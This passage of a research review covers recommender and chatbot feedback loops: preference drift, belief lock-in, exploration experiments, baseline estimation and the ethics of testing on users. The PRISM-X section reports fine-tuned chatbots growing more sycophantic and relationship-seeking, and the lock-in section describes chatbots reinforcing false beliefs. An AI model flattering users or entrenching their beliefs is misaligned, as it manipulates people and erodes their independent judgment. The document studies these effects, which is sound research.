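Suppose the news app generates its stories, half about crime and half about politics, and the two kinds share no features. Readers want crime stories more, by 0.1. With no reference data, *τ* = 1, *β* = 0.1 and a very large *K*, the ratio of crime to politics stories is multiplied by *e*^gap each round, where the gap is how much more readers want crime stories.

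| Round | Share of crime stories | Gap in preference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.10 |
| 5 | 62% | 0.12 |
| 10 | 79% | 0.26 |
| 20 | 99.7% | 0.69 |

For the case without reference data (*η* = 1), Wei and colleagues prove that any single output can be an equilibrium, where the model produces nothing else and users want nothing else. They also prove that an output with a large enough head start takes over. When outputs have no features in common and *K* is very large, the theorem requires the output to already make up more than 87.5% of what the model produces (for the *τ* of 1 used here), and users' preferences to lie within 0.25 of its features. The crime stories above took over from a much weaker position, so takeover can also happen when these conditions aren't met.

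With enough reference data, there is only one equilibrium, and the loop reaches it from any starting point. The theorem's condition is

*η*·(*L*ₚ + 2*L*_w) < 1, with *L*ₚ = 2*e*^(2*τ*)·(2 + *e*^(2*τ*)) and *L*_w = 2*τ*·*e*^(4*τ*).

*L*ₚ limits how strongly a difference between two models carries over to the next round, and *L*_w does the same for a difference in preferences. When the condition holds, each round brings any two starting points closer together, as in the convergence proof for performative prediction. The condition is strict. At *τ* = 1, reference data must make up more than 99.7% of the training set. At *τ* = 5, the value in the paper's experiments, users' picks must make up less than one ten-billionth of it. In practice, far less reference data can be enough. In the news example, making half of the training data an even mix of crime and politics brings the share of crime back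 to 50%.

It also brings the gap in preference to zero, although readers began with a slight preference for crime. At equilibrium, *w* equals the average features of the model's outputs, whatever people wanted at the start. In this model, reference data prevent a single output from taking over, but they also replace people's original preferences with ones that match the outputs the data help to shape. Wei and colleagues give an algorithm for choosing reference data that efficiently steer the loop toward a chosen result, and they acknowledge that an operator could also use it to suppress content.

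#### What the experiments tested

The main experiments retrained an image generator for 20 rounds on pictures from ten classes, with a formula simulating the users. When the simulated users initially preferred airplanes and the training data contained no real images, the share of airplanes rose from about 10% to more than 95%. Cats came to dominate in the same way when the users initially preferred cats. When 90% of the training images were real, the shares of all ten classes stayed close to equal in both cases. The results were similar for a small language model trained on news articles. After ten rounds without real articles, sport made up more than 90% of its output.

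These runs provide little evidence about how preferences change, because the preferences hardly changed. They support the theory's claims about the model better than its claims about people. With *β* = 0.01, users keep 82% of their original preference vector after 20 rounds. The simulated airplane fans wanted only airplanes from the start, so the loop couldn't make them want airplanes more. When Wei and colleagues raised *β* to 0.3, airplanes came to dominate the output more slowly, because preferences first drifted toward the still balanced images. With 90% real images, the two groups' images became similar even though most of the original difference between their preferences must have remained.

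*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of retraining on people. It simulates 100 authors writing with help from a shared language model over 200 steps. Their writing became more alike in every version, but faster and to a greater degree when the shared model kept updating on what they wrote. Giving more weight to each author's own writing in the updates preserved more variety, raising the final diversity score from 0.057 with no such weight to 0.171 with the maximum. Personalization therefore reduced convergence among authors in this simulation, whereas in Jiang and colleagues' model it drives a single user to an extreme.

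### The lock-in hypothesis

Chatbots may create a similar loop in people's beliefs. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that chatbots learn beliefs from people, repeat them back with added authority, and then learn them again, until a population settles on a false belief that new evidence no longer changes.

One mathematical model of this loop has one AI and *N* − 1 people, all trying to estimate the same number. Everyone gets a new noisy measurement at each step. People also hear the AI's current estimate and give its stated confidence a weight of *λ*₂, while the AI gives each person's stated confidence a weight of *λ*₁. People treat the AI's estimate as independent evidence, though it is partly based on their own earlier reports. They therefore count the same evidence twice, which inflates their confidence, and the AI learns that inflated confidence in the next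 round.

Each loop from people to the AI and back multiplies confidence by (*N* − 1)·*λ*₁·*λ*₂. If this product is above 1, recycled confidence grows exponentially while genuine evidence accumulates at a constant rate, and the group converges to the true value with probability 0. If the product is at most 1, the group converges to the true value with probability 1. With 100 people, the product exceeds 1 when the weights *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ are both just above 0.1.

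Two features of the model limit its conclusions. First, the threshold is easy to cross only because the AI's total trust in people grows with their number. If the AI averaged their reports instead, giving each person a weight of 1/(*N* − 1), the loop would lock in only when *λ*₂ exceeded 1, that is, when people trusted the AI's belief more than their own. Second, the model counts any value other than the exact truth as a "false" belief. The early errors of 100 people partly cancel out, so the group may settle close to the right answer, but it is more worrying that the group's confidence grows until no later evidence matters.

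Qiu and colleagues then simulated 100 people with a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, and used the same model as an authority that saw the group's views in its prompt. On all four topics they tried, including whether population decline is good for young people, opinions converged near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. But the researchers instructed the simulated people to take an "unambiguous stance" in fewer than ten words and described the authority as knowledgeable, which pushed them toward agreement and extremes. Because of this, and because nobody retrained the authority, the simulation illustrates the hypothesis more than it tests it.

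For evidence from real use, they analyzed WildChat, a year of conversations between 167,062 users and versions of ChatGPT. They extracted the concepts in users' messages and measured the variety of those about morality, politics and religion. Variety fell over time in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5. The trend turned downward after all three model updates they could study. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures of variety pointed to a decline after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

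The turning points are the most direct evidence, since most outside influences would not change abruptly on those dates. But they don't establish that there is a loop, because a new version differs from the old one in its style, abilities and refusals as well as its training data, and any of these could change what people ask about. People may also mention a narrower range of concepts without having changed their beliefs. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and recommend randomized experiments.

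### Sycophancy with real and simulated people

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Leqi and colleagues (2026) observed both halves of such a loop in people, but not a complete cycle. They brought back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbot answers two years earlier. The participants talked with four models, two of which had been fine-tuned on the earlier ratings, without knowing which was which.

An AI grader scored the models' replies after fine-tuning as more sycophantic, by 0.50 points on a ten-point scale, and more inclined to seek a personal relationship, by 0.63 points. With reply length and the other traits held constant, people's preference ratings were 2.25 points higher out of 100 for each extra point of sycophancy and 1.11 points higher for each extra point of relationship-seeking. A company that retrained on these new ratings would presumably strengthen both traits further, but Kirk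 and colleagues did not run a second round of training.

They also looked for feedback within conversations. Using conversations with at least three user turns, they predicted each side's score from both sides' scores one turn earlier. For comparison, they had GPT-4o play each participant.

| Effect of one side's score on the other's next score | Real people | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, model to user | 0.057 | 0.057 |
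| Sycophancy, user to model | 0.151 | −0.084 |
| Relationship-seeking, model to user | 0.074 | −0.016 (not significant) |
| Relationship-seeking, user to model | 0.139 | −0.084 |

With real people, sycophancy on either side was followed by more on the other. With simulated people, the model became less sycophantic after the user became more so. But the reinforcement between real people and models was weak. Multiplying the two sycophancy coefficients gives 0.009, so less than a hundredth of a change in one side's sycophancy returns to that side. If each side's sycophancy persisted from turn to turn at the same rate *a*, the loop would raise the combined rate to about *a* + 0.09. In Jiang and colleagues' linear model, sycophancy would then grow without limit only if *a* were above 0.91. The coefficients also come from observed conversations, so a shared cause, such as a turn toward an emotional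 subject, could account for part of them.

The difference between real and simulated people matters here because preference-dynamics models also simulate people. The simulated participants reproduced the overall ranking of the four models, with a correlation of 0.98 in estimated popularity. But they identified an individual's favorite model only 32% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, and they got the direction of a feedback effect wrong. A simulator can therefore match average preferences and still misrepresent how people and a policy influence each other.

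Kirk and colleagues also report some evidence that preferences are stable. Between 2023 and 2025, the share of participants who used chatbots daily rose from 5% to 32%. When participants reread their own earlier descriptions of how an AI should behave, 92% agreed that the descriptions still fit, although nearly half made some edits. People may be inclined to agree with what they wrote before, and the study had no comparison group that avoided chatbots. Still, the result is some evidence that heavy use doesn't quickly change everything people want.

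### How an estimated baseline drifts

These studies suggest that an anti-manipulation objective would measure a smaller shift as the logs fill with data from people the policy has already influenced, because a baseline estimated from those logs would move toward the influenced state. None of the studies has tested this.

Suppose readers' interest in crime would stay at 30% without the app, but the app raises it by five percentage points a month until it reaches 60%. Each time the company refits the model, it uses the average interest in its earlier logs as the baseline. The table compares a company that keeps three months of logs with one that keeps them all. Shifts are in percentage points.

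| Month | Readers' interest | True shift | Measured shift, last three months of logs | Measured shift, all logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 45% | 15 | 10 | 10 |
| 6 | 60% | 30 | 10 | 17.5 |
| 9 | 60% | 30 | 0 | 11.7 |
| 24 | 60% | 30 | 0 | 4.4 |

With three months of logs, the company measures how fast its readers are changing rather than how much they have changed in total. Once readers stop changing, the measured shift is zero, so a penalty based on it is also zero and the app keeps leading with crime. Keeping every log delays the drift, but the early months count for less as new logs accumulate.

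In Jiang and colleagues' simulation, interest in the most strongly reinforced items can rise by about 0.01 per step, or about 50 over 5,000 steps. Measured against the average of the previous 100 steps, the shift at the end is only 0.5. Measured against the average of all the steps, it is 25, so keeping every log recovers half of the true shift when interest rises at a steady rate.

In Wei and colleagues' model, the measured shift in preferences shrinks almost to zero. In the crime and politics example, the gap in readers' preferences grows by 0.59 over 20 rounds, but a company that used the previous round as its baseline would measure a shift of 0.03. At any equilibrium, it would measure zero. Fixed reference data don't help, because they record what the model should produce, not what people used to want.

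The AI in Qiu and colleagues' model treats people's current beliefs as if it had played no part in forming them, which is essentially the same mistake this company makes. In their model, though, each person's private measurements stay accurate throughout, so the loop leaves the uninfluenced evidence intact. The problem is that nobody reports that evidence separately.

The inference is weakest if people recover. When interests restart, as in Khritankov and Pilkevich's model, some readers in the logs are always close to their original state. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) builds on hedonic adaptation, the psychological idea that people return to a baseline opinion some time after a temporary change. If that is right, the company could get a rough estimate of the baseline from readers who have spent a few months away from the app. But readers choose when to take a break,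 and those who leave may differ from those who stay. An average over everyone in the logs would also still drift, so the company would have to identify the recovered readers.

The drift also depends on how the company estimates its baseline. Carroll and colleagues infer each user's initial preferences from that user's own history, so their method could avoid this problem for users whose history the company has kept since the first day, but not for new users already influenced by other apps or by friends who use this one.

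Freezing the baseline at its original value would stop the drift but introduce the opposite error. If readers' interest reaches 60% with the app, but a much-discussed trial would have raised it from 30% to 40% without the app, the app's influence is 20 points. A baseline frozen at 30% would make that influence look like 30 points.

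## How much does randomized exploration help?

A company could avoid both a drifting baseline and a frozen one if it could measure its app's influence directly. Exploration, which means deliberately varying the app's recommendations to learn their effects, can partly measure that influence.

In the linear example, the logs hid the app's influence because each reader's extra crime news always matched their interest. Suppose the app now adds a random amount every week:

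*x*(*t*) = *u*(*t*) + *s*·*z*(*t*).

Here *z* is a random number with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, which the company records, and *s* sets the size of the variation. Interest in the next week is then

*u*(*t*+1) = (*a* + *b*)·*u*(*t*) + *b*·*s*·*z*(*t*) + noise.

The first term still mixes persistence with influence, but the second depends only on influence, so the company can estimate *b* by comparing readers who happened to get more crime news with similar readers who happened to get less. A much-discussed trial would raise interest in both groups, so it wouldn't distort the comparison.

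### How much data this takes

If the company has *n* reader-weeks of data, where a reader-week is one reader followed for one week, the standard error of *b* is about

(outcome noise) / (*s*·√*n*).

Outcome noise is the standard deviation of the part of next week's interest that the model can't explain. The table assumes it is 0.5.

| Size of the random variation, *s* | Reader-weeks needed for a standard error of 0.02 |
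|---|---|
| 0.05 | 250,000 |
| 0.1 | 62,500 |
| 0.2 | 15,625 |

The company could collect 62,500 reader-weeks from about 1,200 readers in a year. Readers would hardly notice a variation of 0.1, because with this much outcome noise their interest already has a standard deviation of about 1.15. If the true *b* is 0.2, a range of two standard errors either side would put the policy's influence after five weeks between 0.37 and 0.47. The company would then know that its policy exceeded the cap of 0.3, which it had appeared to meet when the model attributed everything to persistence.

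Real influence may be much weaker. To distinguish a *b* of 0.02 from zero, the company would need a standard error of about 0.01, which requires 250,000 reader-weeks at *s* = 0.1. Separate estimates for 100 kinds of reader would require 25 million reader-weeks. Inferring interest from clicks also adds noise, and doubling the noise quadruples the data needed.

### Small changes for everyone or large changes for a few

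Unless influence is linear, small variations provide little information about a baseline with no extra crime news. For a reader with an interest of 1, that baseline is ten standard deviations from the usual recommendation when *s* = 0.1. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues point out that Laplace noise, which has heavier tails than normal noise, can in principle produce any recommendation and so guarantees overlap. But with a standard deviation of 0.1, it would remove all of this reader's extra crime news in only about one week in 2.8 million.

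Suppose the first few extra stories have most of the effect, so that going from none to the usual amount raises next week's interest by 0.5, while small changes around the usual amount have an effect of only 0.2 per unit. The company would then estimate 0.2 from small random variations and underestimate its influence by more than half.

The app could instead follow its policy in 99% of reader-weeks and withhold all extra crime news in the other 1%, chosen at random. Among 62,500 reader-weeks with an interest near 1, it would withhold the extra news in 625. Comparing these with the rest would estimate the total one-week effect with a standard error of 0.02. This is as precise as the estimate from adding a little noise every week, and it doesn't assume that influence is linear.

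### Weighting responses by their probability

When the app chooses among separate stories, the company can estimate how a new policy would do by inverse-propensity weighting, which Krauth and colleagues' correction also uses. Each log entry *i* needs the situation *cᵢ*, the story the app chose *aᵢ*, the response *rᵢ*, and the propensity *π*₀(*aᵢ*|*cᵢ*) under the old policy. The estimate for a new policy *π* is

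*V̂*(*π*) = (1/*n*) Σ*ᵢ* [*π*(*aᵢ*|*cᵢ*) / *π*₀(*aᵢ*|*cᵢ*)]·*rᵢ*.

The old policy's probability cancels out on average, so each story counts in proportion to how often the new policy would choose it. The response can be a click or, if the company can measure it, next week's interest. If it is next week's interest, the difference between the estimates for "lead with crime" and "lead with politics" is the estimated effect of choosing crime over politics on interest a week later.

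The company should record the propensity when it serves the story, because it may not be able to reconstruct the policy after a later update. It should also check that its exploration is random. The upper confidence bound method, for example, always picks the top-scoring story, so its propensities are all one or zero and reweighting doesn't work.

Small propensities make the estimate noisy. Suppose the old policy led with crime in 2% of 10,000 visits, and the company wants to know how often readers would open the lead story if the app always led with crime. The estimate depends on about 200 visits, each with a weight of 50. If readers open 40% of crime leads, the estimate's standard error is 4.5 percentage points, compared with 0.5 points if the app had led with crime on every visit.

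A common remedy is to clip the weights at some maximum, which reduces noise but also biases the estimate. Kiyohara, Narita and colleagues (2025), in *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning*, use clipped weights to require that a new policy almost certainly earns at least a set minimum reward. If *w* is the clipped weight times the response, then with probability at least 1 − *δ* the policy's true value exceeds

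mean(*w*) − √(2 ln(2/*δ*)·var(*w*)/(*n* − 1)) − 7*w*max·ln(2/*δ*) / (3(*n* − 1)).

In the crime example, with *δ* = 0.05 and a maximum weight of 50, this guarantees a click rate of only about 24%, although the true rate is 40%. If the old policy got clicks on 30% of its leads and the company required a new policy to achieve at least 95% of that rate, the test would reject the new policy, even though it is much better.

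Kiyohara and colleagues found similar caution when they simulated a film recommender from real ratings. The old policy could show 800 films, and another 200 were new. Their method almost always met the 95% requirement, while earlier methods often fell well below it. But their method hardly ever recommended a new film, because new films never appear in the old log, so any probability a policy gives them adds nothing to its guaranteed reward. Kiyohara and colleagues therefore propose deploying a policy several times and relaxing the requirement as earlier deployments build up a safety margin. In further tests, this allowed the recommender to explore new items without breaking the requirement.

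"Safety" here means protecting reward. To protect people's preferences, the method would need an upper bound on harm instead of a lower bound on reward. Clipping can only lower an estimate of something positive, which is cautious for rewards but not for harm. If a company used the same formula to estimate how far a policy shifts interest, clipping a weight of 50 to 10 would remove four-fifths of the shift that weight multiplies.

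### Random videos in a live feed

*KuaiRand* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022) presents data from a randomized trial on Kuaishou, a Chinese video app with more than 300 million daily users. From April 22 to May 8, 2022, the app sometimes replaced a recommended video with one drawn at random from a pool of 7,583 that excluded spam and advertisements. The data record 12 kinds of response, including clicks, likes and viewing time, for 1,186,059 showings of random videos to 27,285 users.

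The random recommendations are enough to estimate the average response to individual videos, since each appeared about 156 times. They are much less informative about individual users, who each saw about 43 random videos and nearly 12,000 ordinary recommendations during the month the data cover. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to an occasional random video in a personalized feed, not how their interests would develop if every recommendation were random.

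The researchers started with more than 200,000 users but kept only those who had seen at least ten random videos. This probably favours heavy users, and it would also remove anyone who quit the app early because of the random videos. They withheld the probability of a replacement for commercial reasons, but once a replacement happened, each video in the pool was equally likely to be chosen.

Gao and colleagues didn't measure preference change, but their data could support a limited test of it. A researcher could check whether people randomly shown a cooking video later watched more cooking videos than people randomly shown a sports video. Because chance determined which video they got, a difference would be evidence that the video influenced their preferences, or at least their behavior.

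### Serving exploration and learning from it

Exploration changes both what people see and the data that later models learn from. An ordinary experiment measures these two effects together. *PIE* (Mahajan, Qu and colleagues, 2023) separated them in a four-week experiment on Facebook Watch, a video service with more than 1.25 billion monthly viewers.

The experiment divided users into four groups. Two groups got exploratory videos, which made up about 6% of what they saw, and two did not. Within each pair, one group used a model trained with exploration data and the other used a model trained without it. Both models had the same amount of training data. The main outcome was the number of "strong creator connections", cases where a user engages with the same video creator at least a set number of times within a set period. The table compares the other three groups with the group that had neither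 exploratory videos nor a model trained on exploration data.

| Group | Engagement | Strong creator connections | Connections with new creators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory videos only | −0.53% | +0.55% | +0.11% |
| Model trained on exploration data only | +0.28% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Both | No significant change | +3.50% | +0.85% |

Serving exploratory videos reduced engagement somewhat, while training the model on the resulting data raised it somewhat. Doing both increased creator connections far more than the separate effects would suggest, presumably because the better-informed model could follow up on creators users had just discovered. A test that served exploratory videos without letting the model learn from them would have missed most of this gain.

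The system selected creators it expected each user to like, removed those the user already knew and those it rated as low quality, then used Thompson sampling to choose among the rest. The exploration was therefore far from uniformly random, and the data contain little about creators the system considered a poor match.

The outcome is also ambiguous for anyone concerned about manipulation, because a new connection could mean that the user found a creator they would always have liked, or that repeated exposure made them like the creator. Mahajan and colleagues count both as success, since they want to find more of users' interests "or introduce new ones". An anti-manipulation objective might penalize connections that came from repeated exposure.

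### The long-term value of exploration

Ordinary experiments can also miss benefits that spread through the whole platform. If exploration helps a new video find an audience, users in the comparison group can watch that video too. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem on one of the largest short-video platforms by dividing the videos, as well as the users, between the arms. For example, each arm could have 5% of the users and a separate 5% of the videos, and its users would see only those videos. One arm reserved some places for new and little-watched videos, while the other ran the usual system.

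The researchers counted only positive responses that a video received after leaving the exploration program, to exclude views that exploration itself provided. In the exploration arm, 119% more videos reached 100 such responses within seven days, and 58.5% more reached 1,000. Over three months, the number of videos that reached 10,000, 1 million or 10 million responses rose by about 50% at each level, so exploration also helped videos with large audiences.

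A separate four-week test randomly removed part of the video collection for some users. The number of satisfied daily users, estimated with a model that predicts survey answers, fell as the collection shrank, and the loss grew over time. Su and colleagues conclude that having more videos with an audience improves the long-term experience, but they tested removing random videos rather than adding the ones that exploration helped.

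Their third test most closely resembles the retraining loop. For three months, they trained one model only on data from an exploring system and another only on data from the usual system. Both models then served users through the same system, without exploration. Users were more satisfied with the model trained on exploration data, and its advantage kept growing. This is good evidence that exploration can improve repeated retraining, at least for predicting what satisfies people.

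The model trained on exploration data was also less uncertain, as measured by disagreement among five versions of it. But agreement among models doesn't show that they have identified the policy's influence. Five copies of the news app's model, all fitted by the same weakly penalized ridge regression to logs where *x* = *u*, would all estimate the influence at about 0.45 when it is really 0.2. Su and colleagues also measured disagreement only for items that the usual system would recommend, which gives little information about a baseline without those recommendations.

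KuaiRand, PIE and the tests by Su and colleagues measured engagement, connections with creators, satisfaction or the range of videos that reached an audience. None of them measured how much people's preferences changed because of exploration or the policy it replaced.

### Randomizing the order

A small experiment by Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations*, comes closer to measuring preference change. They paid online workers to read 50 comics, ten from each of five series, and rate each one from 1 to 9. One group of 40 people read the series in rotation, while another group of 38 read all ten comics from one series before moving to the next. Both groups read the same comics, so only the order differed.

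Average ratings were higher in the rotating group for all five series, and the difference was statistically significant for three. The largest difference was 0.57 points, for a liberal political comic. People who read comics less than daily rated that series 1.48 points higher in the rotating group, but daily readers rated it 0.66 points lower. A preference-dynamics model that learned only the average effect would mispredict both groups.

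Liu and colleagues interpret the differences as evidence that preferences can change within half an hour. Boredom, or the contrast with the previous comic, could produce the same differences without any lasting change in taste. Their confidence intervals are probably also too narrow, because the calculation treats each person's ratings as independent. Even so, the design shows how experimenters can study effects that depend on history by randomly assigning people to a few complete sequences instead of randomizing each step.

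### Single steps and long sequences

Long sequences remain a problem, as with the daily coin flips, because random choice rarely produces any particular one. If an app picks one of ten topics at random each day, a given ten-day sequence has a probability of one in 10¹⁰, so an app with 300 million readers would probably not show any of them ten crime leads in a row over ten days. Broadening the question to five or more crime leads in ten days doesn't help much, since only about one reader in 600 would get that many.

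The company can still combine what it learns about single steps into a forecast for a month, as the linear example does with *a* and *b*. But the forecast relies on the model being right about how the steps combine. A person might show no change in interest after one alarming story but respond strongly to the fifth in a week. To check the model's assumption, the company would have to randomize whole sequences or keep some readers on another policy for a long time.

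Exploration itself also influences users' preferences. Jiang and colleagues recommend continuous random exploration, but in their simulation a little noise sped up degeneration by helping the recommender find items in which users' interest grew faster.

In PIE, exploration data helped the recommender increase engagement, and data on how people's interests respond could help a policy influence those interests more effectively. As a precaution, a company that explores to measure influence could avoid using the data to train any policy that isn't constrained by the company's anti-manipulation objective.

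*Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026) proposes that users differ in their saturation point, where more exploration no longer improves their experience and may start to worsen it. If an app applies the same amount of exploration to everyone, some users may reach that point and leave. The experiment would then lose data on the people it affected most.

### Experimenting on people's preferences

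A company may have to test a system on some people to learn how it could manipulate them. Carroll and colleagues cite the cost and risk of collecting data with unsafe policies as a reason to train in simulation. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues raise a similar concern about lending, where randomization would mean charging people random interest rates to see who can repay.

*AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, in Issues in Science and Technology, objects more broadly that social media and generative AI now experiment on people constantly without institutional checks to prevent harm. In medical research, ethicists responded to past abuses by developing rules such as the Nuremberg Code of 1947 and the Belmont Report of 1979.

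One reply is that refusing to experiment doesn't protect people from influence. If the news app leads with crime every day, it already exposes every reader to a treatment with unknown effects. The company can often learn the effects of recommendations already in use by showing some readers fewer of them. In the linear example, showing less crime news is as informative as showing more. Withholding doesn't work for a kind of story the app has never shown, and it can also do harm, for instance if the withheld stories contain health warnings.

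#### Consent

Liu and colleagues' participants knew they were in a study and were paid for it. Gao and colleagues write that Kuaishou's users saw random videos "without user awareness", and present this as an advantage because the responses are then genuine. Telling people that an app is testing whether it can change their tastes could well alter how they respond, but a company could ask for consent to occasional random recommendations without revealing which ones are random.

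*Exploration on Demand* (Bianchi, 2025) proposes a film recommender that lets users turn exploration on or off. When it is on, two-thirds of the list comes from kinds of film the user has seldom watched. To test whether people would want this, Bianchi had a language model choose between lists on behalf of 300 simulated users. The model chose the exploratory list for 72.7% of users in the most favourable setting, which combined a long viewing history with a short list, and for only 37.7% in the least favourable. These simulated choices are weak evidence about what real people would choose.

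People who choose to turn on exploration probably differ from those who don't, and they may turn it on when their interests are already changing. Comparing the two groups would mix these differences with the effect of exploration. The company can avoid this by randomizing recommendations among people who have agreed to exploration, but the result may not apply to people who refused.

A person can consent to random recommendations without saying which changes to their preferences they would welcome. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) argues that designers need to know people's meta-preferences, or preferences about their own preferences. Someone might enjoy gambling videos but not want to become more interested in gambling, and an experiment could leave such videos out for that person. *Characterizing Manipulation from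 AI Systems* also considers asking people directly, but warns that platforms' interests conflict with some users' meta-preferences and that respecting other meta-preferences may be unethical.

#### Limiting the dose

A company could also limit how far exploration departs from the usual recommendations. Smaller variations affect each person less but require more people. For a standard error of 0.02 in the linear example, halving *s* from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the number of reader-weeks from 15,625 to 62,500. If harm is proportional to the size of the variation, total harm doubles. If harm grows with the square of the variation, total harm stays the same. If it grows faster than that, as it might with addictive material, smaller variations do less harm overall.

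Exploration may also burden some users and benefit others. In PIE, users who got exploratory videos without the improved model engaged less, while users who got the improved model without exploratory videos engaged more. A company that kept exploring on the same users would be burdening them for everyone else's benefit.

#### Randomizing among acceptable actions

The news app could also randomize only among stories its editors would be willing to lead with. It would then collect no data on the effects of unacceptable stories, but it wouldn't need any as long as the policy can never choose them. Those stories must be banned rather than penalized, because the model has no data from which to calculate the penalty.

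The rule must cover sequences as well as single stories, because one crime lead may be acceptable when 30 in a row are not. The editors could allow, say, no more than two a week. But once a reader has had two, the probability of showing a third that week is zero, so the company can't learn from its logs how a third would have affected the reader.

Choosing the set in advance would also make outside review more practical. Bird, Barocas and colleagues, in *Exploring or Exploiting?*, point out that autonomous systems can now experiment on users, which raises unresolved ethical questions as well as technical ones. An ethics board could review the set of stories the system may choose from, the largest dose any reader may get, and when the experiment must stop, but it could not review a million random recommendations one at a time.

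## What can held-out groups and held-out logs show?

To measure the effect of a whole year of recommendations, a company can randomly assign some people, called a held-out group, to stay off its policy for a year and compare them with everyone else. Randomizing single recommendations shows little about that effect.

Companies can also keep logs from earlier or different policies out of training and use them to test each refitted model. A related practice is to mix a fixed set of reference data into every round of training. Of the three methods, only the held-out group measures a baseline trajectory directly.

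### What each practice reveals

In the earlier linear example, persistence is 0.7, influence is 0.2, and three fits predict the logs of the policy *x* = *u* equally well. The table shows how much of this week's interest each fit predicts will remain next week under each of three policies.

| Fit (*a*, *b*) | Current policy, *x* = *u* | Earlier policy, *x* = 0.5*u* | Held-out readers, *x* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
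| (0.9, 0) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| (0.45, 0.45) | 0.90 | 0.675 | 0.45 |
| (0.7, 0.2), the true values | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

If the company trains on a random 80% of its current logs and tests on the other 20%, it checks only the predictions for *x* = *u*, where all three fits agree. Splitting the logs by reader or by date has the same weakness, because the same policy chose the recommendations in both parts. Such a test can detect that a model has memorized its training data, but not that it estimates influence incorrectly.

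Logs from a period when the app ran *x* = 0.5*u* would expose both wrong fits, but they test the model only on actions the earlier policy took and on readers as they were then.

A held-out group that sees no extra crime news provides a baseline without any model. In this group, an average of 70% of interest remains after a week. The company must give the group the same reference policy that its anti-manipulation objective uses as a baseline. Carroll and colleagues penalize shifts relative to a baseline for each user, but nobody can observe one user both on and off the policy. A held-out group can therefore check the model's average estimate but not its estimate for a particular person.

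Training on reference data changes the model's fit, so predicting those data well afterwards is only weak evidence that the model is accurate. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, adding enough reference data changes where the retraining loop settles.

The company could still learn something about the loop by refitting the model with and without the reference data and comparing the two estimates of influence. But as with any comparison of policies that ran at different times, a difference between the estimates might only reflect a change in persistence between those times.

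### Separating changed readers from changed recommendations

Suppose the news app leads with crime for one group of readers and with politics for another. At first, the crime group opens 30% of its lead stories and the politics group opens 40%. A month later, the crime group opens 60% and the politics group still opens 40%. The crime leads may have changed the first group's preferences, but a much-discussed trial could also have made crime stories more interesting that month.

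*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google studied the way people learn to notice or ignore the ads on search pages. Google first gave two groups the same treatment to confirm that they were comparable, then gave them different treatments for months. Afterwards, it gave both groups the same treatment again and compared how often they clicked. Any remaining difference had to come from what they had seen earlier.

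The news app could likewise end its experiment by giving both groups crime leads for a few days, though this would itself affect both groups. If one group opened 60% of those leads and the other 30%, the 30-point difference would measure how much the earlier crime leads had changed readers.

This method gives no results until the treatment ends, so Hohnhold and colleagues added a second comparison. Each day, they drew a new random sample from a large pool of users on the ordinary system and gave it the experimental treatment for that day only. Both groups then had the same treatment that day, but only the long-term group had already had it for weeks or months. The daily comparisons showed the change as it happened.

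*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports on ten changes Google made to the number and ranking of ads. After each change, users' willingness to click moved toward a new level along a roughly exponential curve. The paper attributes these shifts to the quality of the ads users had previously seen or clicked. Google later cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half.

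These experiments are good evidence that a system's past choices change how people respond to it. They are weaker evidence about preferences, since someone who learns to ignore bad ads may want the same things as before. Google also tracked browsers by their cookies, so the people who stayed in the study were those with long-lasting cookies, who may be unusual. Hohnhold and colleagues reply that such a bias would not explain why ad quality predicts the results. Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019) also designed experiments to measure how different ads change LinkedIn members' behavior over time, in *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*.

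It is harder to treat two groups identically when the recommender is personalized. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* reports a field experiment in which a temporary campaign to promote social good had lasting effects on engagement. The evidence suggests that the recommender learned from people's behavior during the campaign and changed their feeds. Two groups on the same policy may thus see different stories if their histories differ. The news app could avoid this by showing both groups the same few stories, chosen without regard to anyone's history.

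### What longer experiments have found

Most experiments are too short to measure slow changes. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects the experience of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Typical experiments last from three days to three months, but a few have run much longer.

In one experiment, Facebook took a random group of users and removed some of the rules that favored high-quality content in their feeds. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts and other items. After two years, they were less active than other users. At the music service Pandora, the effects of changing the number of ads could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months.

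The Pandora researchers also tried to estimate the long-term effects from observational data, but a range of statistical methods gave biased estimates, sometimes with the wrong sign. A company that replaces a held-out group with a model fitted to ordinary logs could make similar errors.

Complete reversals such as Facebook's seem to be rare. In an analysis of 200 Netflix tests, two weeks of data would have led to the same decision as two months in 95% of cases. But a company that caps its influence on preferences needs to know the size of an effect as well as its direction. The experts estimated that changes to social media ranking take about a month to reach half of their long-term effect on daily use. If the effect approaches its long-term level exponentially, a two-week test would capture only about 29% of the long-term effect.

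Some platforms already keep held-out groups for long periods. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Collis) describes a group that Facebook kept free of its experimental changes. The group provided a nine-year experiment on advertising. Netflix periodically keeps a small share of its members on an older recommender. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) analyzes one such test, with 8,559,252 subscribers over 60 days. The test measures the effect of recent improvements to the recommender, not how people would have changed without Netflix's recommendations.

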